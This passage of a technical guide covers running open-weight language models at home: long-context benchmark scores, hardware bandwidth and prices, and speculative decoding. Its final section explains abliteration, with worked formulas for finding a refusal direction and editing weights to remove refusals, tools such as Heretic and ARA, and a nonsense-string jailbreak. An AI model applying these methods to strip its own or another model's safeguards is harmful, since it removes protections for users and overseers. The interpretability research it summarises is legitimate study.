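| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 75.1 → 42.7 | 91.1 → 62.8 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 99.2 → 98.4 | 68.5 → 55.1 | 94.3 → 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.5 → 92.2 | 77.7 → 73.0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 98.2 → 93.8 | 78.3 → 78.3 | – |
| Nemotron 3 30B | 88.8 → 52.0 | 49.4 → 27.8 | – |

The last three models scored zero on MRCR at every length, even at 8,000 tokens, so their scores can't be used to measure the effect of length. The Qwen3.5 scores drop little as length increases, and they are probably the best guide here to Qwen3.8-27B, which builds on the same architecture.

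The prompt also shares the window with the reply. The recall score of gpt-oss-120b fell only from 88.2 to 83.5 as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, but dropped to 52.6 at 128,000. Its window is 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of that length leaves no room for reasoning.

Yen and colleagues also wrote 12 tasks in which the answer does not appear in the text. In six of them, the model has to keep track of something that changes. In one, there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the model reads a long list of swaps before saying where the balls on one table ended up. Averaged over these six tasks, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-35B both did clearly better than simple guessing strategies at 8,000 tokens, but only about as well as guessing by 16,000. In the other six, the model has to learn a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. On these, Gemma 4 31B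 did better than guessing up to 128,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5-35B did worse than guessing throughout.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. A Qwen3.5 model worked through the cup swaps one by one and used up its token allowance at swap 817. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 didn't help further. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, so an agent that can write and run a short script may do much better.

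A model that scores well on artificial tests may still do poorly on real documents. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on several kinds of long-context task. Kimi Linear 48B averaged 63.5 on controlled tasks up to 128,000 tokens, but only 29.4 on two sets of realistic questions about long documents. Across all the models, scores for retrieval were almost unrelated to scores for understanding large amounts of code. The two smallest open-weight models by total parameters, Kimi Linear and Qwen3-30B-A3B, came 24th and 26th overall.

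A current model of this size can sometimes look up a clearly stated fact at 128,000 tokens, but may fail to keep track of many changes at 16,000. The limit for most tasks is probably somewhere between. Heavy quantisation of the cache can lower the usable length further.

### Models with their refusals removed

None of the 17 models in RULER, the 26 in ATLAS or the 30 in LEAPS had its refusals removed, so these results apply to uncensored models only by analogy. An edited copy keeps the original's advertised window and rotation speeds. But abliteration changes weights that feed into later layers' queries and keys, and a small error that is harmless in a short chat might matter when a query has to match one key out of 100,000. Fine-tuning could also affect long-context performance, especially if all the training examples are short. Even developers' own post-training often lowered scores on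 Yen and colleagues' 12 tasks compared with the base model.

The short benchmarks usually used to check an edited model for damage would miss this kind of problem. A direct test would run the original and edited models on the same long prompts and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Hsieh and colleagues supplied the start of each model's answer, partly to prevent refusals. Without that step, an uncensored model could score higher only because it refuses less often.

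### What fills a window in practice

English text averages roughly four tokens for every three words. The table uses that ratio, and about ten tokens per line of code, to estimate some typical loads. The sizes are assumed for illustration, and real cases vary widely.

| Content | Assumed size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's instructions | 3,000 words | 4,000 |
| Its tool descriptions | 25 tools at 300 tokens each | 7,500 |
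| Source files it has read | 10 files of 400 lines | 40,000 |
| A long report | 100 pages of 400 words | 53,000 |
| A novel | 90,000 words | 120,000 |
| A role-play chat | 2,000 tokens of character description and 300 exchanges of 250 tokens | 77,000 |

On these assumptions, the coding agent uses 11,500 tokens before the user types anything. The instructions alone would nearly fill a 4,096-token window, which was Ollama's default in 2025. This is one practical reason for the minimal harness and short system prompt that Gerganov preferred.

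Benchmark texts give a sense of how long real documents are. Hsieh and colleagues found that they average about 8,000 tokens in LongBench, 20,000 in LooGLE and 200,000 in InfiniteBench. Most of these texts would fit in Qwen3.8-27B's native window, but the longest would need a quantised cache to fit on a 24 GB card.

A 16 GB card with a 16-bit cache has room for about 62,000 tokens, which is too few for the role-play chat. Accuracy may become a problem well before that limit. A story keeps changing who is where, who knows what and who has the key, and the model has to work out the current state from hundreds of messages. This is more like the cup game than the search for a needle. With a short, up-to-date summary of the situation near the end of the prompt, the model can look up much of this instead, which these models do far better.

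## What hardware sets the speed and the size of model

A model that fits in a computer's memory can still be too slow to use. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, while prefill speed depends mainly on how much arithmetic the processor can do per second. Buyers of home hardware usually have to trade speed against memory capacity, because the fastest memory comes in the smallest quantities.

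### Decode and memory bandwidth

To write one token, a dense model has to read nearly all its weights and the whole KV cache once. If memory delivers $B$ bytes a second, the weights take $W$ bytes and each of the $T$ tokens in the context adds $c$ bytes of cache, then

$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{B}{W+cT}$$

The 4.5-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B has 15.6 GB of weights, and a 16-bit cache adds 64 KiB per token. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, reads 1,792 GB a second, so with a short prompt it can generate at most 115 tokens a second (1,792/15.6). With 131,072 tokens in context, the cache adds 8.6 GB and the limit drops to 74 tokens a second. An 8-bit cache raises it to about 89.

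The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 55.6 billion operations per token. At 115 tokens a second, that is 6.4 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion, though half of that depends on a shortcut for specially pruned models. The remaining 1,676 trillion is still about 260 times what decode needs.

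This is why modest computers decode faster than their processors would suggest. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, compared an M2 MacBook with an A100, a data-centre GPU. The A100 could do arithmetic about 200 times faster but had only 20 times the memory bandwidth, so Karpathy expected the MacBook to be about 20 times slower.

The table compares the limit for a short prompt with measured speeds, in tokens per second. Qwen3.6-27B is an earlier model of the same size.

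| Hardware | Model and size of weights | Limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8-27B, about 15.6 GB | 115 | 81 |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.6-27B, 19 GB | 94 | 55 |
| RTX 3090 | Qwen3.6-27B, 16.8 GB | 56 | about 37 |
| Mac with M4 Pro | Qwen3.8-27B, 16.8 GB | 16 | 11.8 |
| Mac with M1 Max | Qwen3.6-27B, 16.8 GB | 24 | 10.6 |
| Mac with basic M5 | Qwen3.6-27B, about 12 GB | 13 | 8.8 |

The higher RTX 5090 speed comes from the Hugging Face model page *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, and the lower one from Kyle Hessling, who averaged 19 runs in llama.cpp. A user on Qwen's discussion page tested the M4 Pro, and the M5 result comes from oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B-3bit*. Most of these machines reach 60–75% of the limit, so that range is a reasonable guess for a dense model on untested hardware.

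The M1 Max reaches only 45%. In a test by the blogger jeanfbrito, an RTX 3090 was 3.5 times faster than the M1 Max. jeanfbrito attributes the gap to bandwidth alone, but the RTX 3090 has only 2.3 times the bandwidth, which doesn't explain the whole difference. The M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021, may also have lacked the computing power to unpack 4-bit weights and a compressed cache quickly enough.

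Software also affects speed, especially with long contexts. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide gives speeds for a 1-bit copy of that model on a B200, a data-centre GPU. With the original llama.cpp code, speed fell from 63 tokens a second on a short context to 21 at 65,536 tokens. After Unsloth rewrote parts of the code, the same hardware ran at 49 tokens a second at 65,536 tokens.

### Prefill and arithmetic

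During prefill, the runtime uses each weight it reads for hundreds of tokens at once, so reading the weights is no longer the bottleneck. The time depends on the number of operations, which has two parts. Multiplying by the $N$ weights takes $2N$ operations per token. Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the prompt length:

$$\text{seconds}\ge\frac{2NT}{F_w}+\frac{2L\,H_q\,d\,T^2}{F_a}$$

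$L$ is the number of full-attention layers (16 in Qwen3.8-27B), $H_q$ the number of query heads (24) and $d$ their length (256). $F_w$ and $F_a$ are the operations per second that the hardware can do on weights and on attention. On an RTX 5090, $F_w$ is 1,676 trillion if the runtime multiplies the weights at the full 4-bit rate, and $F_a$ is about 210 trillion if it does attention at 16 bits. The table compares the resulting limits with the times to the first token in FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*.

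| Prompt (tokens) | Weights | Attention | Limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,967 | 0.07 s | under 0.01 s | 0.07 s | 0.13 s |
| 61,775 | 2.0 s | 3.6 s | 5.6 s | 8.5 s |
| 121,625 | 4.0 s | 13.9 s | 17.9 s | 26.3 s |
| 242,686 | 8.1 s | 55.3 s | 63.3 s | 90.3 s |

For the long prompts, the measured time is consistently about 1.5 times the limit, so the assumptions are probably close to what the software does. Doubling the prompt from 121,625 tokens more than triples the wait. A model of this size with full attention in all 64 layers would need at least 221 seconds for attention alone on the longest prompt.

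Slower machines fall much further behind in prefill than in decode. The basic M5 in oMLX's test read its prompt at 218 tokens a second. It would take 4.7 minutes to read a 61,775-token report at that rate, then another minute to write a 500-token summary. The RTX 5090 would take about 15 seconds for both. People who mostly send short questions will hardly notice the difference in prefill, but anyone who uses a coding agent or pastes in long documents will.

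### Machines and prices in late 2026

The limits below are in tokens per second, for the 15.6 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B with a 16-bit cache.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit, short prompt | Limit at 131,072 tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC without a separate GPU | Often 32–128 GB | 96 GB/s | 6 | 4 | $450 for 32 GB of memory alone |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 18 | 11 | $3,999 at launch in 2025 |
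| Mac Studio, M5 Max | Up to 128 GB | Up to 614 GB/s | 39 | 25 | From $2,499 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Up to 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 77 | 50 | From $5,499 |
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 115 | 74 | About $4,300–6,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (card only) | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 115 | 74 | About $13,250 |

AI data centres have bought so much memory that every kind of machine in the table now costs more. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, reported that the RTX 5090 had risen from $1,999 at launch to $4,288 by August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* puts the cheapest air-cooled cards at at least three times the list price, or about $6,000. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest available prices in ten countries, found that graphics card prices rose 35% in the three months to early November.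 In the US, the entry-level RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month.

Among single GPUs, an RTX 5090 is the fastest choice for a model of about 27 billion parameters, but larger dense models soon exceed its memory. A whole computer can cost less than the card alone. Windows Central found an HP desktop with an RTX 5090 on sale for $4,390, $410 less than the cheapest separate card on Newegg. The desktop had only 16 GB of main memory, though, so it would be poorly suited to splitting a large model between the GPU and main memory. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, has three times the memory of the RTX 5090 at the same bandwidth. Wccftech (2026) put its price at $13,250, after a rise of more than 50%.

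**Several GPUs.** Two cards can hold a model that is too big for one. llama.cpp normally gives each card a share of the layers. The cards then work in turn and pass only one small vector between them for each token, so a slow connection has little effect on speed. With this split, the second card adds memory but no speed for a single user. Two RTX 3090s, with 48 GB of memory in total and a bandwidth of 936 GB a second each, would still have a limit of 60 tokens a second on Qwen3.8-27B.

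The alternative, tensor parallelism, splits every matrix so that both cards read their halves at the same time. This could raise the limit to 120 tokens per second, but the cards must combine their results about twice per layer, or 128 times per token. If each exchange took 20 microseconds, they would add 2.6 milliseconds to the 8.3 that reading takes, lowering the limit to about 92 tokens per second. The link's latency matters more than its bandwidth because each exchange carries only about 10 kilobytes.

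**Macs and other machines with shared memory** can hold much larger models than a gaming card because their GPUs can use nearly all the memory. Apple's *Mac Studio* page gives the bandwidths in the table, and Stout's *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* gives the starting prices, which are for configurations with far less than the maximum memory. The 512 GB version starts at $22,299. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, $15,500 of that is for the memory upgrade, which costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did in 2025.

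Macs have been slow at prefill. In early 2025 the developer Awni Hannun, in tips that Willison reproduced, gave a 7-billion-parameter model a prompt of 120,000 tokens on an M2 Ultra. The model took 350 seconds to read the prompt, but then wrote 31 tokens a second. Apple (2026) advertises up to 4.3 times faster AI performance for the M5 generation, which would help, but manufacturers' "up to" figures rarely hold for every task.

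The DGX Spark and computers with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ have up to 128 GB of memory, with a bandwidth of roughly 260 GB a second. AMD recommends about 24 GB for Qwen3.8-27B, so the model fits easily on these machines but runs slowly. The spare memory can hold long contexts. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes running the model on one Spark with a window of 1,010,000 tokens. Filling that window would take at least 16 minutes even at the RTX 5090's prefill rates, and the Spark is considerably slower. With the window full, 15.6 GB of weights and an 8-bit cache, the Spark could generate fewer than 6 tokens a second.

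In **a PC with only a CPU**, two channels of DDR5-6000 memory deliver at most 96 GB a second. At the usual 60–75% of that limit, Qwen3.8-27B would write about four tokens a second, slower than most people read. Prefill is worse, because a CPU that sustains 2 trillion operations a second would read about 36 tokens a second and take nearly half an hour to read a prompt of 60,000 tokens. Smaller models run acceptably.

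Main memory used to be a cheap but slow way to run large models. Warwick (2026), in *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450*, reported the $450 price in October, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* gives $3,399 for 128 GB. The larger amount costs nearly twice as much per gigabyte, which makes a machine for very large models especially expensive to build.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit slow memory

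A mixture-of-experts model reads only its active parameters for each token, so it can run well in slow memory if there is enough of it. At 4.25 bits per weight, the 116.8 billion parameters of gpt-oss-120b take up 62 GB. In ordinary DDR5 memory, a dense model of that size would be limited to 1.5 tokens a second. But gpt-oss-120b has only 5.1 billion active parameters, about 2.7 GB, so its limit is 35 tokens a second. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, ran at about 82 tokens a second on Willison's 64 GB M2 MacBook Pro.

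On fast GPUs, models with few active parameters run well below the speed that memory bandwidth would allow. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports 214 tokens a second for the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, bandwidth would allow about 1,000. The GPU reads so little data for each token that other delays, such as starting hundreds of small operations, take up most of the time. Even so, the model ran more than twice as fast as Qwen3.8-27B on the same kind of card.

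### Splitting a model between GPU and main memory

If some of a dense model's layers stay in main memory, the CPU processes them. The GPU and CPU take turns, so their times add up:

$$\text{seconds per token}\ge\frac{W_{\text{GPU}}}{B_{\text{GPU}}}+\frac{W_{\text{main}}}{B_{\text{main}}}$$

A 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti reads its memory at 448 GB a second. If it holds 12 GB of Qwen3.8-27B and the remaining 3.6 GB is in main memory, which runs at 96 GB a second, each token takes 27 milliseconds on the GPU and 38 on the CPU. The CPU handles less than a quarter of the weights but takes more than half the time, and the limit is about 16 tokens a second. If the card could hold the whole model, the limit would be 29.

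In this arrangement the weights stay where they are, and only small vectors cross the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU. This card's link carries about 32 GB a second, so if the GPU had to fetch those 3.6 GB for every token, each token would take more than 100 milliseconds longer.

With mixture-of-experts models, it's better to move only experts to main memory than whole layers. AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* describes a user's test on a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti with a context of 100,000 tokens. The model's 35 billion parameters take at least 18.6 GB in MXFP4, so part of the model must have been in main memory, but it still generated 44 tokens a second.

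Prefill loses the advantage of sparse experts. Each token in gpt-oss-120b uses only 4 of 128 experts per layer, but a batch of 512 tokens will use nearly all of them. For large batches, llama.cpp can copy the experts to the GPU, which does the arithmetic much faster than the CPU. If 40 GB of experts are in main memory and the link carries 64 GB a second, the maximum for a full-width PCIe 5.0 slot, copying them takes 0.63 seconds per batch. The model can therefore read at most about 820 tokens a second. Batches of 2,048 tokens would raise this to around 3,300, but would use more working memory on the GPU.

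The Hugging Face page *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* advises against setting the number of GPU layers by hand, because any explicit value turns off llama.cpp's automatic fitting.

### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves most of the arithmetic idle, so a computer can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity by having a small, fast drafter guess the next few tokens. The main model then processes all the guesses in one pass, as in prefill. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token, and starts again.

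The runtime accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$, where $q$ is the probability the drafter gave the token and $p$ is the probability the main model gives it. If it rejects the token, it samples a replacement from the whole vocabulary in proportion to $\max(0,p-q)$. These rules reproduce the main model's distribution exactly, so a poor drafter slows generation without lowering the quality of the output.

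Suppose each guess has the same chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, the drafter proposes $k$ tokens, and each draft costs a fraction $c$ of a full pass. If checking takes no longer than an ordinary pass, then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{(1-\alpha)(1+kc)}$$

Drafting four tokens at a time, each taking 5% as long as a pass of the main model, makes generation 2.8 times as fast if the main model accepts 80% of the guesses, but only 1.2 times as fast if it accepts 30%. Code and lists are easier to guess than unusual prose.

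Many recent models include their own drafter, called a multi-token prediction (MTP) head. A user on Qwen's discussion page reports that the MTP head raised Qwen3.8-27B's speed from 69 to 140 tokens a second on an RTX PRO 6000. The Hugging Face page for the NVFP4 copy lists an increase from 82 to 156 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 with a separate 1.4 GB drafter.

The M4 Pro test on the same discussion page shows how the method can fail. The user asked Qwen3.8-27B to count to 200, which produces predictable text, and to list rare French words, which are harder to predict.

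| Software | Counting | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, no speculation | 11.9 tokens/s | 11.8 tokens/s |
| Ollama, four drafts | 11.4 tokens/s | 5.1 tokens/s |
| MLX, with speculation | 38.4 tokens/s | 20.3 tokens/s |

In Ollama, speculative decoding never increased the speed, and on rare words it cut the speed by more than half. If the model accepted every drafted token while counting, each round produced five tokens and took as long as five ordinary passes. That would happen if drafting each token took as long as a full pass ($c=1$ in the formula), or if checking five tokens at once took much longer than checking one. The user gives the first explanation but did not inspect the code. There was no MLX run without speculative decoding for comparison, but 38 tokens a second is about twice what bandwidth allows at one token per pass.

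The best number of draft tokens varies with the hardware. AMD recommends four for its Ryzen AI Max+ and two for one of its graphics cards, while *MTP+llama.cpp*, another post on Nvidia's forum, found five best on a DGX Spark. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Unsloth measured 59 tokens a second without speculation, 87 with two draft tokens and 64 with five. Mixture-of-experts models probably benefit less from long drafts because each extra token uses other experts, so checking the draft requires reading more weights. Serving many users at once also reduces the gain because it already uses the spare computing capacity that speculation relies on.

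Support for speculative decoding can take time to arrive. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, every method Hessling tried for using it with that model on an RTX 5090 failed, so Hessling went back to plain llama.cpp.

An abliterated model can use a drafter made for the original model. The drafter may propose a refusal where the edited model would answer, but the edited model will usually reject those tokens, so the mismatch only slows the reply.

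### GLM-5.3 and the largest models at home

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is near the upper limit of what a person can run at home. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the full model has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, with 18 billion active. At 4.5 bits per weight, Flash needs 180 GB, and Unsloth's 4-bit files of it range from 157 to 200 GB. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 NVFP4 GGUF*, a 4-bit file of the full model, is 445 GB.

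A machine with 128 GB of memory can hold only heavily compressed copies of Flash. The top next-token prediction from Unsloth's 120 GB 3-bit copy matches the original model's about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the 200 GB copy. The 3-bit copy can run at no more than about 40 tokens a second on a DGX Spark.

A Mac Studio with 256 GB can hold Flash at 4 bits. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) reports that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB, which puts each under $11,150. Flash reads about 10 GB of weights per token, which limits the Mac to 119 tokens a second, though mixture-of-experts models often run far below their limit. A PC with an RTX 5090 and 256 GB of main memory could also hold Flash. If four fifths of the active weights were in main memory, the limit would be about 12 tokens a second, and the main memory alone would cost around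 $6,800.

The full GLM-5.3 fits on the 512 GB Mac Studio and can generate at most about 51 tokens a second there. Two linked 256 GB machines would cost less, and each could hold half the layers. They would run one after the other, so the second machine would not make a single reply faster.

Old server parts are another option, or were before memory prices rose. In TechTechTech's Hacker News discussion *GLM-5.2*, a commenter called segmondy described running that model, which has the same architecture as GLM-5.3, at about 6 tokens a second on a machine that had cost $2,400. The machine had two RTX 3090s and held the experts in 512 GB of slow DDR4 memory. At that speed, a reply of 2,000 tokens takes about five and a half minutes. Segmondy used the model for planning and single, well-prepared requests rather than long interactive sessions.

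For most people, paying for access is much cheaper than buying the hardware. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, so the $22,299 price of a 512 GB Mac would buy about 5 billion. The Mac would need more than three years to generate that many, running continuously at its theoretical maximum speed. Z.ai also charges $1.40 per million input tokens, while the Mac's owner has to pay for electricity.

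Z.ai's service runs only Z.ai's own version of the model, so someone who wants an edited copy without buying the hardware has to rent a machine. Four data-centre GPUs with 141 GB each would hold the 4-bit file and leave over 100 GB for the cache. At an assumed $3 per GPU per hour, they would cost $12 an hour. The price of the Mac would cover about 1,860 hours, or an hour a day for five years. The user also has to load 445 GB onto the machine for each session or pay for storage between sessions, and the prompts are processed on the rented machine rather than at home.

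## How abliteration removes refusals from the weights

Abliteration grew out of research into what makes a model refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, and showed that a simple edit to the weights permanently removes this direction. Later methods refine the edit or try to replace it, and researchers still disagree about what the direction represents.

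### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They gave both sets to each model and recorded the residual stream at the chat-template tokens that follow the user's message. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply. They then averaged the vectors for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

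$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

The prompts in each set cover many subjects, so averaging removes most of the details particular to a single prompt and leaves what the harmful prompts have in common.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers per token instead of the 5,120 in Qwen3.8-27B. If the harmful prompts average (5, 3) and the harmless ones (2, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit-length refusal direction $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The dot product of $\hat r$ with any vector gives that vector's component along the refusal direction, which is 5.4 for the average harmful prompt and 0.4 for the average harmless one.

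The calculation produces one candidate for each combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

### Does the direction cause refusals?

To test whether the gap between the two averages affects the reply or is only a by-product, Arditi and colleagues altered the residual stream while the models were running. They used 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

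In one test they removed the component along $\hat r$ from every token's vector at every layer:

$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer, and a separate safety classifier marked many of the replies as unsafe. In the other test, the researchers added $r$ at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

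Experiments that remove the direction suggest that a model needs it to refuse, and experiments that add it suggest that it is enough to produce a refusal, at least for the kinds of request in the test sets.

A smaller experiment suggests that some jailbreaks also work through this direction. Arditi and colleagues found that appending a certain string of nonsense text to a harmful request stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string reduced the component along $\hat r$ to about the level of a harmless prompt, and the attention heads that normally contributed most to that component shifted their attention from the request to the nonsense. The experiment covered only one string and one small model, so it is only an illustration.

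Arditi and colleagues call $\hat r$ the refusal direction because of what it does, but they acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description.

### Moving the edit into the weights

Removing a component at every layer requires a specially modified runtime. Arditi and colleagues got the same result by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream:

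$$W'=(I-\hat r\hat r^{\top})\,W = W-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}W)$$

Take the two-number example again, with this matrix:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat r^{\top}W=(2,\;3),\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2-1.2&1-1.8\\1-1.6&3-2.4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.8\\-0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (2, 1), the original matrix writes (5, 5) to the residual stream, and the component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), and the component is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The component is 0 for every input, because both columns of $W'$ are perpendicular to $\hat r$ and the output is always a weighted sum of those columns.

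The residual stream is the sum of these matrices' outputs. If none of those outputs can have a component along $\hat r$, no vector in the stream can have one either, and the model behaves exactly as it would if that component were removed during inference. The edit has to cover the table that gives each token its first vector, the output matrix of every attention layer and the output matrix of every feed-forward network. For text, that makes 129 matrices in Qwen3.8-27B. A mixture-of-experts model has many more because every expert has its own output matrix. In gpt-oss-120b, the experts alone account for 4,608.

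The edit removes half of the matrix's output dimensions in the example but only one of 5,120 in Qwen3.8-27B, which is why a model can lose most of its refusals and keep most of its abilities. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of the edit at less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What later methods change

The original edit can still damage a model. Young summarises an earlier comparison of tools in which the change in scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Most later methods try to reduce this damage, while some try to remove refusals that the original edit leaves behind.

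One source of damage is that harmless prompts also have a component along $\hat r$. It is 0.4 in the example, and the edit sets it to zero along with the 5.4 of the harmful prompts. Projected abliteration, which Young credits to Jim Lai, first removes the part of $\hat r$ that lies along the average harmless vector $m$:

$$r_\perp=\hat r-\frac{\hat r\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

With $m=(2,-1)$, this gives (0.44, 0.88), or about (0.45, 0.89) after scaling. The average harmless prompt has no component along the new direction, so removing that direction does not change the prompt, while the average harmful prompt still has a component of 4.9. Another remedy is to set every vector's component to the harmless average instead of zero. Young cites a case in which plain ablation made a recurrent language model produce nonsense, but this correction kept it coherent.

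The edit also shortens the rows of a matrix. The rows of $W$ have lengths of 2.2 and 3.2, and those of $W'$ have lengths of 1.1 and 0.8. The change in a real matrix is much smaller, but later layers were trained on activations of a certain size, so Lai's norm-preserving version rescales each row to its original length. Rescaling the rows separately can restore some of the component along $\hat r$ that the edit removed, because that component cancels only when the rows keep their proportions to one another.

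Other methods remove several directions at once. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, the edit becomes

$$W'=(I-RR^{\top})\,W$$

Requests about weapons, self-harm and hacking may trigger refusals in different ways, so a single average may represent none of them well. Piras and colleagues sort the harmful prompts into clusters and compute a direction for each. Gabliteration uses the directions along which harmful and harmless prompts differ most. Removing each additional direction also removes something the model might have used for other purposes.

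All these versions require choices about which layers to edit and how strongly. Weidmann's program Heretic automates them. It edits the model, counts how many harmful prompts still produce typical refusal phrases, and measures how far the model's answers to harmless prompts have moved. It then undoes the edit and tries another, guided by the results so far. The measure of movement is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $p_i$ for the first token of a reply and the edited model's probabilities $p'_i$:

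$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p'_i}$$

If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the edited one gives them 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.026. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Stronger edits usually remove more refusals but increase the divergence, so the search produces several models with different trade-offs rather than a single best one.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), also by Weidmann, does not use a refusal direction at all. It records what each attention and feed-forward output matrix receives and produces for harmless and harmful prompts. For each matrix it then fits a change of the form

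$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, so the change has a low rank. The fit rewards three things: keeping the outputs for harmless prompts as they were, bringing the outputs for harmful prompts close to those for harmless ones, and moving them away from where they started. The original edit is a special case in which $B$ is $-\hat r$ and $A$ is $\hat r^{\top}W$. ARA can also capture a refusal signal that is spread over several directions, though it may fit the particular prompts too closely.

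Weidmann says ARA is most useful on the newest models, where removing directions "tends to be woefully inadequate". Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models and found no uniform pattern.

### One direction or many?

If a single direction controls refusal, one edit should be enough to remove it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this by computing sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For harmful requests, the larger sets gave hardly any more control over refusals, and one direction was enough to produce or suppress them.

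More than one direction can work, however. Wang and colleagues used three statistical methods that give different directions, and all three worked in Qwen. In Llama, principal component analysis did not work, plausibly because it subtracts the average difference between the two sets of prompts before looking for patterns. Arditi and colleagues call that average difference the refusal direction.

An abliterated model may still refuse requests if its system prompt tells it to. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the direction for harmful requests had little effect on these refusals. Removing directions computed specifically for them worked no better. Removing five such directions from Llama failed to suppress the refusals, and removing several from Qwen made its replies incoherent.

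This might help explain an odd result in the 2024 paper. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% when given Meta's default one, which contains safety guidelines. Edited Qwen models, whose default prompt is minimal, showed no such drop. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts did not fully account for the difference.

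Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the main case for many directions. Instead of averaging, they searched by gradient descent. They began with a random direction and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful prompts and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A further condition kept answers to harmless prompts close to the original when they removed the direction. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every mixture with non-negative weights also worked:

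$$\{\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N:\ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\}$$

Such a set is a cone, which with two directions is the wedge between two arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions they sampled worked badly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

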